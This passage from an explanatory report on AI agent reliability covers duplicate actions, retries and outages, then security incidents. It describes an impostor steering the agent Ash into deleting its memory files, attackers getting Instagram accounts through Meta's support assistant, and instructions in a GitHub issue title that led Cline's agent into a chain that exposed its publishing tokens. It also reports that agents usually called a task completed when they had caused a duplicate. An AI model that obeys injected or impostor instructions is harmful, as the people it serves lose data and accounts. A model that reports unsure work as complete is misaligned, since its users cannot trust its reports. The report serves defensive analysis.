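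Telling agents to act exactly once also reduced duplicates. When Li removed this instruction for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve. Most of that increase came from weaker models. People seldom include this instruction in their requests, so the problem is probably worse in everyday use than the table shows.

Users would rarely learn of a duplicate from the agent. In 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

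### A careful check that didn't help

One of Li's runs shows how a duplicate can happen even when the agent checks. Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce version 1.0.5 of an invented product called Juniper on LinkedIn and another platform. On LinkedIn, it went as follows:

1. The agent posts the announcement and gets a timeout.
2. It lists the company's recent LinkedIn posts and doesn't find the announcement.
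3. It posts the announcement again, and this time LinkedIn confirms it.
4. It lists the posts once more, then opens a ticket, emails the team and reports the task as completed.
5. The original request takes effect, 90 seconds after the agent sent it, and the announcement is on LinkedIn twice.

The result of the check in step 2 was correct at the time but went out of date. GPT-6 Astra avoided the duplicate in the same situation by asking a human operator. The simulated operator looks up what happened and replies after 15 minutes, by which time the delayed post has arrived.

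Li proves that no rule based only on checking can avoid this. An agent that always finishes the task within some time *T* when its first request is lost must send the request again. But the first request might instead be delayed and take effect after more than *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is the time a new item needs to show up in a listing. Until the request takes effect, the agent sees the same thing as if it had been lost, so it sends the request again and the action happens twice.

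Waiting before checking works if the maximum delay is short and known. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds gave the correct result in 99% of runs. But few services publish their maximum delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the correct result in only 84% of runs, and the average task took 50 minutes.

Checking whether an action succeeded can also give agents false confidence. Agents duplicated 28% to 31% of non-repeatable actions when they could look up the result, but only 13% when the service offered no way to do so, because leading models then usually asked the operator. Li also tested a protective program that told the agent it would verify any repeated request. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often, and its duplication rate for delayed requests rose from 50% to 71% because the program couldn't detect those requests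 either.

### Idempotency keys

Payment companies had already solved this problem for ordinary software. The program sends an idempotency key with each request, a label the service uses to perform the action only once even if the request arrives several times. Li's billing service, which follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, responds with the original charge when a second request has the same key and details. If the key is the same but the details differ, the service rejects the request.

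A key would have prevented the double announcement. The original request and the retry would have carried the same key, so the service would have ignored whichever arrived later. With a key, the agent can retry without knowing whether the first request was lost, succeeded or is still on its way.

At first, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one. After Li changed the services to accept keys for all eleven, agents attached them in 98% of runs with faults, though nobody had told them to. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. With delayed requests, agents that reused their original key sent 432 retries and caused no duplicates. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to it.

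### Model, harness or tool design

Li also estimated how much the model, the harness and tool design each contribute to duplicates. Tool design means whether an action accepts a key, and whether and how soon the agent can look up its result. For faults that a check can resolve, the model accounted for 53% of the differences the statistical analysis could explain, and tool design for 30%. For requests that were delayed or delivered twice, tool design accounted for 81% and the model for 8%.

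These shares depend on what Li chose to test. Among leading models alone, the model's share on resolvable faults fell to 39%, because those models behave more alike. Li also decided to separate the two kinds of fault after planning the study. In the planned analysis, which combined them, the model's share was only 9%, which obscures how much a better model helps after a lost reply. The results from adding keys are stronger evidence, because Li changed only the tools and the duplicates mostly disappeared.

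The choice of harness made little difference. GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI caused duplicates in 27% to 30% of runs, compared with 26% for a minimal harness with the same models. But these results don't cover everything a harness could do. In a separate test, Li added a layer that automatically retried timeouts, server errors and rate-limit refusals up to three times, as many network libraries do by default. The share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A leading model's habit of checking before retrying did not help, because the layer had already repeated the action by the time the model saw an error.

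### When the key depends on the clock

Someone has to create the key, and the method matters. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose computing it from the action itself:

`k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)`

A hash function turns its input into a short string, and the same input always produces the same string. The payload is the content of the request, such as the recipient and the amount. The timestamp bucket is the current time rounded down to a fixed interval. With 60-second buckets, all requests from 14:03:00 to 14:03:59 share a bucket, so identical requests within that minute get the same key.

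The paper doesn't specify a length for the bucket, but any length leaves room for two opposite mistakes. Here is how both could happen to Ana's agent with 60-second buckets:

| What Ana wants | First request | Second request | Keys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate payments of €40 to one supplier | 14:03:10 | 14:03:40 | Same | The service makes one payment |
| One payment of €40, which the agent repeats after a timeout | 14:03:45 | 14:04:15 | Different | The service may make two payments |

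In the first case, the service returns the original payment's confirmation, so the agent may report that it has made both payments. Including an invoice number in each request would prevent this, because the requests' contents would then differ.

The second mistake can happen only if something recomputes the key. Mansoor and colleagues' procedure computes the key once and reuses it for its retries, which is safe. But if the procedure gives up and the model calls the tool again, the harness may treat the call as a new action and compute a new key. If the retry comes *d* seconds after the first request and each bucket lasts *B* seconds, where *d* is at most *B*, the chance that the two fall into different buckets is *d*/*B*. With a 30-second gap and 60-second buckets, the chance is 50%. One-hour buckets reduce it to less than 1%, but then the service would merge identical payments that Ana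 meant to make separately within the same hour.

Unlike an ordinary program, a language model that retries an email may word it slightly differently, which changes the payload and therefore the key. Under Li's suggestion, the harness would assign one key to each intended action, store it, and use it for every retry, replacing any new key that the model supplies. The harness would still have to recognize that a reworded email is the same intended action.

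### Checking compared with using a key

Mansoor and colleagues wrote a program that uses a key and, after an unclear error, also checks whether the action has taken effect and retries only if it hasn't. They tested it with Google's small Gemini Flash-Lite model on two simulated tasks. One was activating a customer's account and sending a welcome message, and the other was recording an invoice. They ran each task 25 times at each of three fault levels, with and without the program.

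At the highest fault level, duplicates fell from 72% to 20% of runs on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. Success on the invoice task was already 96%, so it had little room to improve. The paper describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but by its own figures, two of the six comparisons narrowly miss the usual threshold.

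The agent without the program also had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the comparison favored the program. When Li tested a similar check-first program on models that could choose to check on their own, Claude Opus 5.5 got every action right in 77% of runs with or without the program. The weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash improved only from 59% to 62%.

In a separate comparison, Mansoor and colleagues found duplicates in about 20% of runs when the agent checked but never retried, slightly better than the roughly 28% when it checked and then retried. Blind retries produced duplicates in about 42% of runs. Each retry gives the agent another chance to cause a duplicate, but an agent that never retries leaves some work undone. The researchers didn't test keys on their own, so it's hard to tell from their results how much the key contributed.

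Checking works even with services that don't accept keys, provided that the agent can look up the result and the listing is up to date. A key also covers requests that are delayed or delivered twice, and it takes no extra time, but only the service can add support for it. A service that expects agents should offer keys for payments and messages, because a duplicate of either reaches someone else.

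### GitHub's plan for thirty times the load

A service that handles every repeated request correctly still has to receive and process them all. GitHub, where developers store code and propose changes to it, began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, according to *An update on GitHub availability* (GitHub, 2026). By February 2026, it had decided it needed to design for thirty times its current scale. GitHub attributed this mainly to a rapid change in how people build software, and said agent-driven development had accelerated sharply since late December 2025.

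Developers merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests (proposed code changes) a month in 2025, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025). The monthly peak was 90 million by April 2026, and GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) put the peak at about 130 million by August. Commits (saved sets of changes) grew from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion in August. The plan is less excessive than it sounds, because commits would reach thirty times their April level in a little over a year and a half if they kept doubling about every four months.

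GitHub doesn't report what share of this activity comes from agents, so the figures are stronger evidence of rapid growth than of its cause. The timing fits GitHub's explanation, and the company can see its own traffic, but it also sells coding agents and has an interest in describing them as widely used.

Each pull request can also involve file storage, automated tests, search, notifications and several databases, so a delay in one can hold up the others. GitHub lists retries among the ways small inefficiencies grow at this scale.

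### Outages from load and outages from defects

GitHub's monthly reports don't support blaming agents for every outage in 2026. GitHub counted between two and six incidents a month from October 2025 to March 2026, then ten in April and nine in May, but only five in August, when traffic was much higher. Oleksy counted two in September (*GitHub availability report*, 2026) and eight in October.

Many incidents were unrelated to load. The table draws on GitHub's April, May, July and August reports. GitHub Actions, which appears several times, runs automated jobs such as tests.

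| Date | What started the incident | Type | Part played by load or retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 9 | A bug applied one installation's rate limit to all users of GitHub's coding agent | Defect | A software update had tripled or quadrupled some requests, so the limit ran out sooner |
| April 27 | Scrapers, programs that copy data in bulk, flooded the search service | Load | Up to 65% of searches failed |
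| May 6 | A database ran out of 32-bit ID numbers for code review comments | Defect | Growth brings such a limit closer |
| May 26 | An automated review suspended the account that GitHub Actions itself uses | Defect | None reported |
| July 24 | Staff canceled a database operation, which unexpectedly deleted a table | Defect | None reported |
| August 6 | A routine update briefly took servers out of a service with little spare capacity | Load | A bug kept machines retrying canceled jobs, which slowed recovery |
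| August 17 | Traffic reached a new peak | Load | A retry bug multiplied requests to a login service |
| August 26 | A burst of events reached a database that was already near its limit | Load | GitHub had to slow incoming work by hand |

GitHub's outage of August 17 lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. At its peak, about 20% of requests to the website and its API failed, according to GitHub's status page. Most services had recovered by 16:36 UTC, but the one that issues access tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, took almost four and a half hours longer. Programs that received errors from it kept retrying, and GitHub had to stop the retries before it could safely restore traffic.

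GitHub calls the outages of August 6 and 17 capacity failures at their core and says that no change to its code or settings caused them. That is a fair account of how they began, since more spare capacity would probably have prevented both. But retry bugs slowed both recoveries, and on August 17 a component also failed to scale up automatically. Agents may have supplied much of the traffic, but the retry bugs and the scaling failure were faults in conventional software.

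An outage can also start with a defect and turn into a load problem. On October 5, a partial network failure at GitHub's cloud provider cut some connections to the databases that GitHub Actions needs. According to Network Incidents' *GitHub outage, 5 Oct 2026, explained* (2026), the service that assigns jobs waited for each call to time out, and the waiting calls piled up until it ran out of memory. Jobs then moved to a healthy region, which didn't have enough capacity for them and began failing too. For about 90 minutes, most jobs on GitHub's own machines didn't start within five minutes. Network Incidents recommends shorter timeouts, so that calls over a broken connection fail quickly instead of piling up. But with shorter timeouts, callers more often don't know whether a request, such as a payment, went through, which makes idempotency keys more important.

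By the end of August, GitHub had added more than three million processor cores and moved more than half of its platform load to Microsoft's Azure cloud. After the August outages, it also began applying consistent retry limits and retry budgets between its own services. A retry budget typically limits retries to a small share of a program's total requests. When a few requests fail, the program can retry them all, but when most fail, it soon has to stop retrying. This prevents the multiplication from 3 to 27 when it would do the most damage.

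### A rate limit set for one person

Services also protect themselves with rate limits, which cap how many requests each user may make in a given time. Suppose a project-management service allows 60 requests a minute per user. Ana makes about 10 when she clicks quickly, and an agent working under her login makes 15. Both are well below the limit.

Ana then asks the agent to update a large project, and the harness splits the work among six parallel threads. Each thread tries to make 15 requests a minute, so together they attempt 90 a minute and use up the allowance of 60 in 40 seconds. For the remaining 20 seconds, the service rejects everything from Ana's account, including her own clicks. If each thread retries once a second, the service rejects 120 requests in that time, twice as many as it accepted in the whole minute. Four threads would have finished the work just as quickly, since they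 would have used the full allowance every minute.

The threads should instead wait for the time given in the refusal, which a well-designed service includes. This works only if the program recognizes the refusal. On May 5, GitHub was adding machines for Actions when it hit one of its own internal rate limits. Its software should have slowed down, but the response code didn't trigger the slowdown, and about 13.5% of jobs requesting a standard machine in the affected region failed.

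Raising everyone's limit would help Ana's agent, but the service would then need capacity for many users who each run six threads. Limits also do little against someone who avoids being counted as one user. The April 27 scrapers used more than 600,000 internet addresses to stay under GitHub's limits, and their requests made up 30% of that day's search traffic.

A separate allowance for each agent would at least keep a busy agent from locking Ana out. GitHub did something similar after the April 9 incident by giving each installation of its coding agent its own credentials, so one installation could no longer exhaust the limit for the rest. But Ana and the six threads all use the same login, so the service can't match a request to the right allowance.

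## Sender names and account claims: who is giving the order

An agent that takes orders through a chat app may get messages from many people, and it has to work out which of them to obey. The most obvious clue is the name above each message, but the sender can usually change that name at will.

### Display names and account IDs

Chat services generally keep at least two identifiers for each user. The display name is what other people see, and the user can change it. The platform assigns the account ID, which is fixed. On Discord, the ID stays the same when someone changes their display name. Telegram gives every account a permanent number, plus a username if the user wants one.

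Showing people the changeable name made sense because a long number is hard to recognize and people have good reasons to change their names. A stranger could copy a colleague's name, but people also judged messages by the sender's habits, as with the message from "Maria" in Section 1, and by what they remembered of earlier conversations. Someone who had refused a stranger's request for private files in the morning would probably have been suspicious if a colleague called "Chris" asked for the same files that afternoon.

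Impostors have always fooled some people, and a language model has even less information than a person for recognizing them. If the harness leaves a morning conversation out of the model's context, the model has no basis for connecting an afternoon request to it.

### The impostor in a new private channel

In early 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which used six agents, each running around the clock on its own virtual machine. The agents had email accounts and access to Discord, and could run any command and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Each had an owner, the person who set it up and controlled its permissions. Other participants could write to the agents but had no authority over them.

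One participant repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, stopped cooperating and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The participant then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account ID hadn't changed and refused.

The participant, still using the name "Chris", opened a new private channel with Ash. The model received none of the earlier conversation there, so it had no record of its suspicions. It concluded from the name and tone of the messages that it was talking to its owner, and did not check further. On the impostor's orders, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of its dealings with people. It also changed its name and reassigned administrative access. According to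 the study's summary, Ash complied with an order to shut down its system too, but the more detailed account describes only preparations.

The impostor's account ID was the same in both channels, but in the private one Ash apparently had nothing to compare it with. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's ID to the instructions the model receives at every turn, so that the agent can check it in any channel. They consider this a partial fix, because a Discord ID doesn't help with email or other apps. These agents could also edit their own instructions, so an impostor who got past the check once could tell the agent to replace the ID.

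One success shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. Several researchers had already tried to impersonate an owner and failed. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, and the result may not hold for other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which ran two of the other agents. The method worked on Ash again after the two weeks ended. A researcher posing as Chris accused a named person of trying to harm Chris and told Ash to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes several participants were asking about the message.

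The study also found more skepticism toward authority claimed in the text of a message. A participant sent an agent fake system commands and tags announcing administrator rights. The agent replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority" and refused more than 14 variations. Ash may have given a display name more credit because it comes from the app and not from the message.

### Allowlists that accepted a name

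OpenClaw can also check senders before a message reaches the model. The person running the agent lists the users it should listen to in a setting called `allowFrom`, and ordinary code rejects everyone else. A convincing tone or the loss of an earlier conversation doesn't affect this check. But developers repeatedly wrote it to compare the list with the sender's name, which can be changed.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers 470 security advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. It closely examines 35 that concerned OpenClaw's connections to messaging platforms. In 13 of these, the allowlist relied on an identifier that users could change. The affected platforms included Telegram, Discord, Google Chat, Matrix and iMessage.

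The flaw is easiest to follow in the plugin for Nextcloud Talk, a chat program that organizations can run on their own servers. Each message arrives with two fields, `actor.id` for the fixed ID and `actor.name` for the display name. Suppose the person running the agent sets `allowFrom: ["alice"]`, meaning the user whose ID is `alice`. The plugin first looked for the sender's ID on the list. If it wasn't there, the plugin looked for the sender's display name. Another user, with the ID `mallory`, could therefore get in by changing one field in their profile:

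| Sender's ID | Sender's display name | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `alice` | Alice B. | Accepted, because the ID matches | Accepted |
| `mallory` | Mallory | Rejected | Rejected |
| `mallory` | alice | Accepted, because the name matches | Rejected |

The rename requires no special permission. OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, though it affected only people who had installed the plugin separately. The developers fixed it by deleting the comparison with the display name. They also removed "name" from the check's possible results, so any code that still relied on a match by name would fail to build.

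OpenClaw's developers deliberately matched senders by name for convenience. An automated test in the Telegram code confirmed that a message from a listed username got through. When the developers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test to confirm that OpenClaw blocks the message.

Telegram usernames are also unreliable because a user can give one up and someone else can claim it. The new holder would then take the old one's place on the allowlist, perhaps without knowing the list existed. Ignoring usernames would have locked out people who were listed by username, so the developers added a repair tool that looks up each listed username and replaces it with the account's permanent number. But the tool can find only the current holder, so if a username had already changed hands, it would presumably save the wrong account's number to the list.

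Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repeated error to OpenClaw's developers writing the connection to each platform separately, with no common code for deciding who a sender was. The researchers argue that one shared function would have prevented all 13 flaws. Later advisories support this diagnosis. In June, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) reported that OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.7 could still match Discord users by display name. In July, GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) described the same flaw for Slack.

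Software can also confuse names that aren't identical. OpenClaw simplified Discord names before comparing them, so two different names could end up the same, according to GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026).

Account IDs are safer than names but awkward for people, who can't easily spot a wrong number in a list. OpenClaw's setup program for Microsoft Teams therefore lets the user enter a name, which it converts to an ID if it has access to the company's directory. The change *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in* made ID-only matching the default, but users can still turn on name matching through a setting with a warning in its name, `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`.

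### The email address that Meta's assistant accepted

An allowlist deals with people who are logged in to an account. Meta's AI support assistant had to help people who couldn't log in, so it had no account ID to rely on. Meta introduced the assistant in March 2026 and let it reset passwords. According to *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness*, a Reuters report in Inside Retail, the assistant was meant to make up for a lack of human support for users locked out of their accounts.

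Attackers found that it would also help them into other people's accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method shown in a video that hackers posted on Telegram:

1. The attacker uses a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from in or near the target's hometown.
2. They request a password reset for the target's Instagram account and choose to chat with the assistant.
3. They ask the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which they control.
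4. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address.
5. The attacker uses the code to reset the password.

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that the request in the third step was as simple as "Just link my new email address", followed by the target's username and the attacker's address. The one-time code, which resembled a security check, proved only that the attacker could read mail sent to the new address. It would have been useful evidence of ownership if the assistant had sent it to the address already on the account.

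Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the failure to a bug in "a separate code path". The system should have checked that the address in the request matched the one on the account and rejected the request if it didn't. Instead, it sent a password reset link to the new address. Meta says the assistant itself "worked properly and functioned as intended".

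Meta's letter doesn't specify whether the comparison was skipped or gave the wrong result. Stack Overflow says it never ran, which goes slightly beyond Meta's wording. Reuters also reports that the assistant reset login details without independently verifying anyone's identity. Meta has an interest in blaming ordinary code instead of its AI, but its promised repair fits its explanation. Before relaunching the tool, it planned to fix the address check at the start of Instagram's recovery process.

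The weakness is better described as a confused deputy problem than as prompt injection, the term used by experts who spoke to Reuters. The assistant could reset any user's password but had no reliable way to establish whose request it was carrying out. The attackers hid nothing and asked directly for what they wanted. Someone who had really lost access to their old mailbox might type the same sentence, so a filter for hostile text would have had little to detect.

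### How many accounts, and which ones escaped

In its filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people. It said the breach began on April 17 and was discovered on May 31, an average of about 450 accounts a day. The attacks may have been much less evenly spread, because instructions began circulating widely on Telegram only on May 31. The total is probably somewhat too high. Meta's letter to Nebraska calls its figure for that state an upper bound, because some people who reset their passwords through the tool may have been the rightful owners.

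The attackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's dormant account and on that of a senior US Space Force official. They also took short usernames, which sell for large sums. Whittaker (2026) notes in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that they could have read direct messages and reached linked accounts. Meta said it didn't know what personal information, if any, they had accessed.

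The attack failed on accounts with two-factor login, because a new password alone wasn't enough to log in. Krebs on Security reports that even a code sent by text message, the weakest kind of two-factor login Instagram offers, would probably have stopped it. As with the safer settings in 1Password, two-factor login protected only the people who had turned it on.

On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta switched off the assistant and canceled the reset links the assistant had sent. It then made affected users prove their identity before they could get back into their accounts, and began reviewing similar recovery tools on its other platforms.

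### What a support worker might have noticed

The wary support worker that Stack Overflow imagines would have had good reason to refuse to move the White House account, which had been dormant for years, to an unfamiliar address. A worker might also have noticed several similar requests for valuable usernames in one shift. But for the thousands of ordinary accounts, a single request would have looked much like one from someone who had changed email providers.

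Support workers also fall for such stories. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can talk human support staff into giving them access to someone else's account, and that AI assistants are just as eager to help. Account theft was a serious problem at Meta long before the assistant existed. The blogger Dissent (2024), in *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better*, quoted a letter in which the attorneys general complained of a "dramatic and persistent spike" in complaints about account takeovers. The letter is evidence that accounts were easy to lose, but not that support staff gave them away. Goldin's remark is about support staff, but it is an expert's judgment without figures.

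The comparison with a careful support worker is also somewhat unrealistic, because many Instagram users had no such person to contact. A security blog that Krebs quotes says recovering an account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system. Victims of the attack told 404 Media they couldn't reach a human. Meta had therefore added the assistant to a process that already involved little human judgment.

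The assistant mainly made attacks easier to repeat. A story that fools one support worker may fail with the next, and staff can warn each other. The assistant accepted the same short request for six weeks, and anyone who had seen the video could copy it. Stack Overflow suggests monitoring for sensitive actions that keep occurring on unrelated accounts. This would not have protected the first victims, but it could have exposed the attack much sooner.

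Stack Overflow also proposes that the program behind the assistant check, outside the chat, that the person is logged in as the account's owner. This would have blocked every attacker, but it would also block the people the assistant was meant to help, who are there because they can't log in. Meta's planned comparison with the address on file is more practical for someone who has only forgotten a password. A user who has also lost access to their old mailbox needs some other proof, such as a code sent to a phone number already on the account. For users with neither, Instagram could send a warning to the old address and wait a few days before changing it. This would give the rightful owner time to object, but it would also delay genuine users.

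### The account, the person and the permission

The fixes for these cases don't all establish the same thing. A platform that acts on messages needs to verify which account sent a message, who controls that account, and whether that person may order the requested action. An account ID establishes only which account sent the message.

If the impostor had stolen Chris's Discord account instead of copying the name, the ID would have been correct in every channel, and Ash would have had even less reason to refuse. The Instagram attackers gained this kind of access, so any message they sent from a stolen account would have carried the right ID. Two-factor login makes such theft harder, and the platform can ask the account holder to confirm a dangerous order through another means of communication. When an agent works under its user's login, the ID also doesn't show which of them wrote a message.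 Proposals for verified agent identity aim to close this gap.

Even when the right person controls the right account, an order may go beyond what that person meant or had the authority to allow. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 security test of an assistant that fixes bugs in code on GitHub. The assistant starts work when a project's owner puts a special tag on a bug report. But people with no right to change the code can also write reports, and the testers showed that such a person could hide instructions inside a link with no visible text. The owner would see an ordinary report and tag it, and the assistant would read the hidden instructions too. The testers used this method to run their own commands on the servers that hosted the assistant. Hidden instructions in a public post also played a part in the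 Cline incident, which the next section describes.

The assistant's developers had assumed that anyone who tagged a report was consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". The tag was good evidence that the owner wanted the bug fixed, but the owner couldn't consent to instructions they had no way of seeing. Owning a project on GitHub also didn't give anyone the right to run commands on another company's servers, so even an owner who had read the hidden text and agreed to it could not have authorized those commands.

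Permissions therefore have to depend on the action as well as the sender. Ash's harness could let anyone in the channel ask for a summary of a document, but accept an order to delete memory files only from Chris's account ID. For a shutdown, it could also require Chris to confirm by another route. These rules would have stopped the impostor in the private channel, whatever the model believed about the name. Chris would have to decide in advance who may do what, and name a deputy who could shut the agent down when Chris is away.

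## Public text read by an agent with publishing access: the Cline release

Cline, an open-source coding agent, had an assistant that sorted bug reports. Unlike the bug-fixing assistant in the last section, which started only when a project's owner tagged a report, Cline's started whenever anyone with a GitHub account posted one. In early 2026, this open access gave a stranger a way to get the access tokens that Cline's developers used to publish Cline.

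### Why anyone can open an issue

An issue is a public post on a project's GitHub page where someone can report a bug, request a feature or ask a question. Anyone with an account can generally open one on a public project, because most bugs turn up on the computers of users the maintainers (the people who run the project) have never met. If those users had to apply for permission first, the maintainers would hear about fewer bugs.

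Letting anyone open an issue was fairly safe because opening one gives no access to the code. A maintainer who finds a command in an issue's title reads it as part of the complaint and doesn't run it. A hostile post could waste people's time but do little else without a maintainer's cooperation.

Automation had already created one exception. Many projects use GitHub Actions to run a job whenever someone posts, and a badly written job may paste the post's text into a line of commands. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes a recent attempt to exploit this. Someone sent at least 83 posts with hidden commands to 61 public projects, most of them within 43 minutes on September 1. The security firm Radware found evidence that the commands ran in only two cases. Programmers can prevent this completely by passing the text as data, much as they prevent SQL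 injection.

### The agent that sorted Cline's issues

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a job that ran an agent on every new GitHub issue, to save themselves from writing the first replies. The security researcher Adnan Khan describes it in *Clinejection* (2026). The job ran Claude Opus 4.5 through Claude Code Action, Anthropic's component for using its coding agent in GitHub Actions. The harness inserted the issue's title into the model's instructions. The agent could run commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

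The component has a setting that controls which outsiders can trigger it, and Cline set it to allow everyone. This was dangerous, but it followed from the agent's purpose of sorting new issues. Most of these come from outsiders, so an agent that ignored them would have had little to sort.

Cline did restrict the job's GitHub token, which could read the code and write to issues but couldn't change the code. The only secret the job could access directly was the model's API key. Someone reviewing these permissions could reasonably have concluded that the worst outcome was a stolen key and some strange replies.

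Khan found that instructions in an issue's title could direct the agent. In tests on a copy of the project, the title contained an instruction to install a small program before continuing. The agent did so every time, though Khan doesn't report the number of attempts. The program was a package for npm, the main service for distributing JavaScript code. An npm package can include a script that runs automatically during installation, so the model had no opportunity to inspect the script before it ran.

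### From the sorting job to the publishing tokens

Building software usually means downloading the same libraries each time, so GitHub Actions lets jobs keep copies in a cache and reuse them. At the time, any job running on a project's main branch could read and write the same cache, whatever its other permissions were. The sorting job therefore shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night.

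An attacker could use this as follows:

1. The attacker opens an issue, and the agent installs and runs the attacker's program.
2. The program fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the real libraries to make room, then saves altered ones in their place.
3. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job loads the altered libraries.
4. Code in those libraries runs inside the nightly job and sends its publishing tokens to the attacker.

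A recent change had made the second step much easier. Jobs can't overwrite a saved library, so an attacker can replace one only after GitHub deletes it. GitHub used to delete surplus libraries only once every 24 hours. On November 20, 2025, it began deleting them as soon as a project's cache exceeded 10 GB, which let an attacker replace the libraries within minutes.

Production releases had better protection because they required a maintainer's approval and the job that made them didn't use the cache. But the nightly tokens could publish production versions too. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for code-editor extensions, tie a token to the publisher rather than to a particular extension. Tokens for npm can be limited to one package, but Cline published the nightly and production versions of its command-line program as the same package.

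### When the tokens were stolen

Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. After three more attempts to reach Cline, Khan published the findings on February 9. The tampered release came eight days later, so the attacker may have learned the method from Khan's article.

Public records contradict this. Michael Bargury recovered the deleted hostile issue from an archive of GitHub activity and reconstructed the attack in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Someone had opened the issue on the evening of January 27, US Eastern time, 12 days before Khan's article. Its title copied one that Khan had used in testing. Khan had tested only on a copy of Cline's project, but that copy was public, so anyone watching Khan's GitHub activity could have found it.

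The theft probably took place between January 29 and February 3. Some reports date it to January 27, but that is the date of the issue, which was opened when it was already 03:51 on January 28 in UTC. The nightly release job normally ran at about 2 a.m., so unless someone started it by hand, the attacker couldn't have obtained the tokens before the early hours of January 29. Khan also found suspicious failures in the nightly job between January 31 and February 3, which showed signs of a cache-tampering tool that Khan had released.

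| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the sorting agent |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| January 28, 03:51 | An unknown person opens the hostile issue |
| January 31 to February 3 | Nightly releases fail in a suspicious way |
| February 9 | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan they have working tokens |
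| February 11 | Cline tells Khan it has revoked all the tokens |
| February 17, 11:26 | Someone publishes the tampered version |
| February 17, 19:30 | Cline marks that version as deprecated |

Khan's article got the flaw fixed, but by then the attacker probably had the tokens. Cline later told Khan that its slow response had been "unacceptable".

### Eight hours on npm

Cline had tried to replace its tokens on February 9. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), this worked for the two extension stores, but staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the stolen one active. They checked npm's page for managing the organization's tokens, which showed none active because it didn't list the stolen one.

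On February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official security advisory, the only change from the previous version was an added install script that installed the OpenClaw agent.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that the security firm StepSecurity detected the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline published a corrected version almost eight hours later and then revoked the token. PointGuard AI's *Cline CLI Supply Chain Attack Installs OpenClaw* reports about 4,000 downloads, which is close to the program's normal eight-hour total, given its usual 90,000 or so downloads a week. Automated systems probably made some of these downloads, so fewer than 4,000 people may have been affected. Cline's editor extensions, which had passed five million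 installations, were not affected.

Cline calls the added package benign and says that "no malicious code was delivered". OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and installing it doesn't connect it to anyone's accounts. But people who wanted a coding tool also got, without being asked, a second agent that could run commands on their computers. Someone with the same token could just as easily have delivered a program that stole passwords.

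Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low, which fits what happened. Bargury objects to the low severity in Cline's advisory, and the objection is reasonable given what the flaw allowed. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw, partly because the same account had just tried a similar attack on a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The harmless package fits this explanation, but the link between that account and the February release is circumstantial.

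### Old weaknesses and a new way in

Khan (2024) had already shown in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* that an attacker could use the shared cache to move from one job to another. According to Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, GitHub let jobs write to the cache for hours after they had finished and at first considered this intended behavior. GitHub later blocked these late writes but left the cache shared. The weakness didn't depend on AI, and attackers also used it against TanStack, a set of tools for web developers, by proposing a change to the code, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*.

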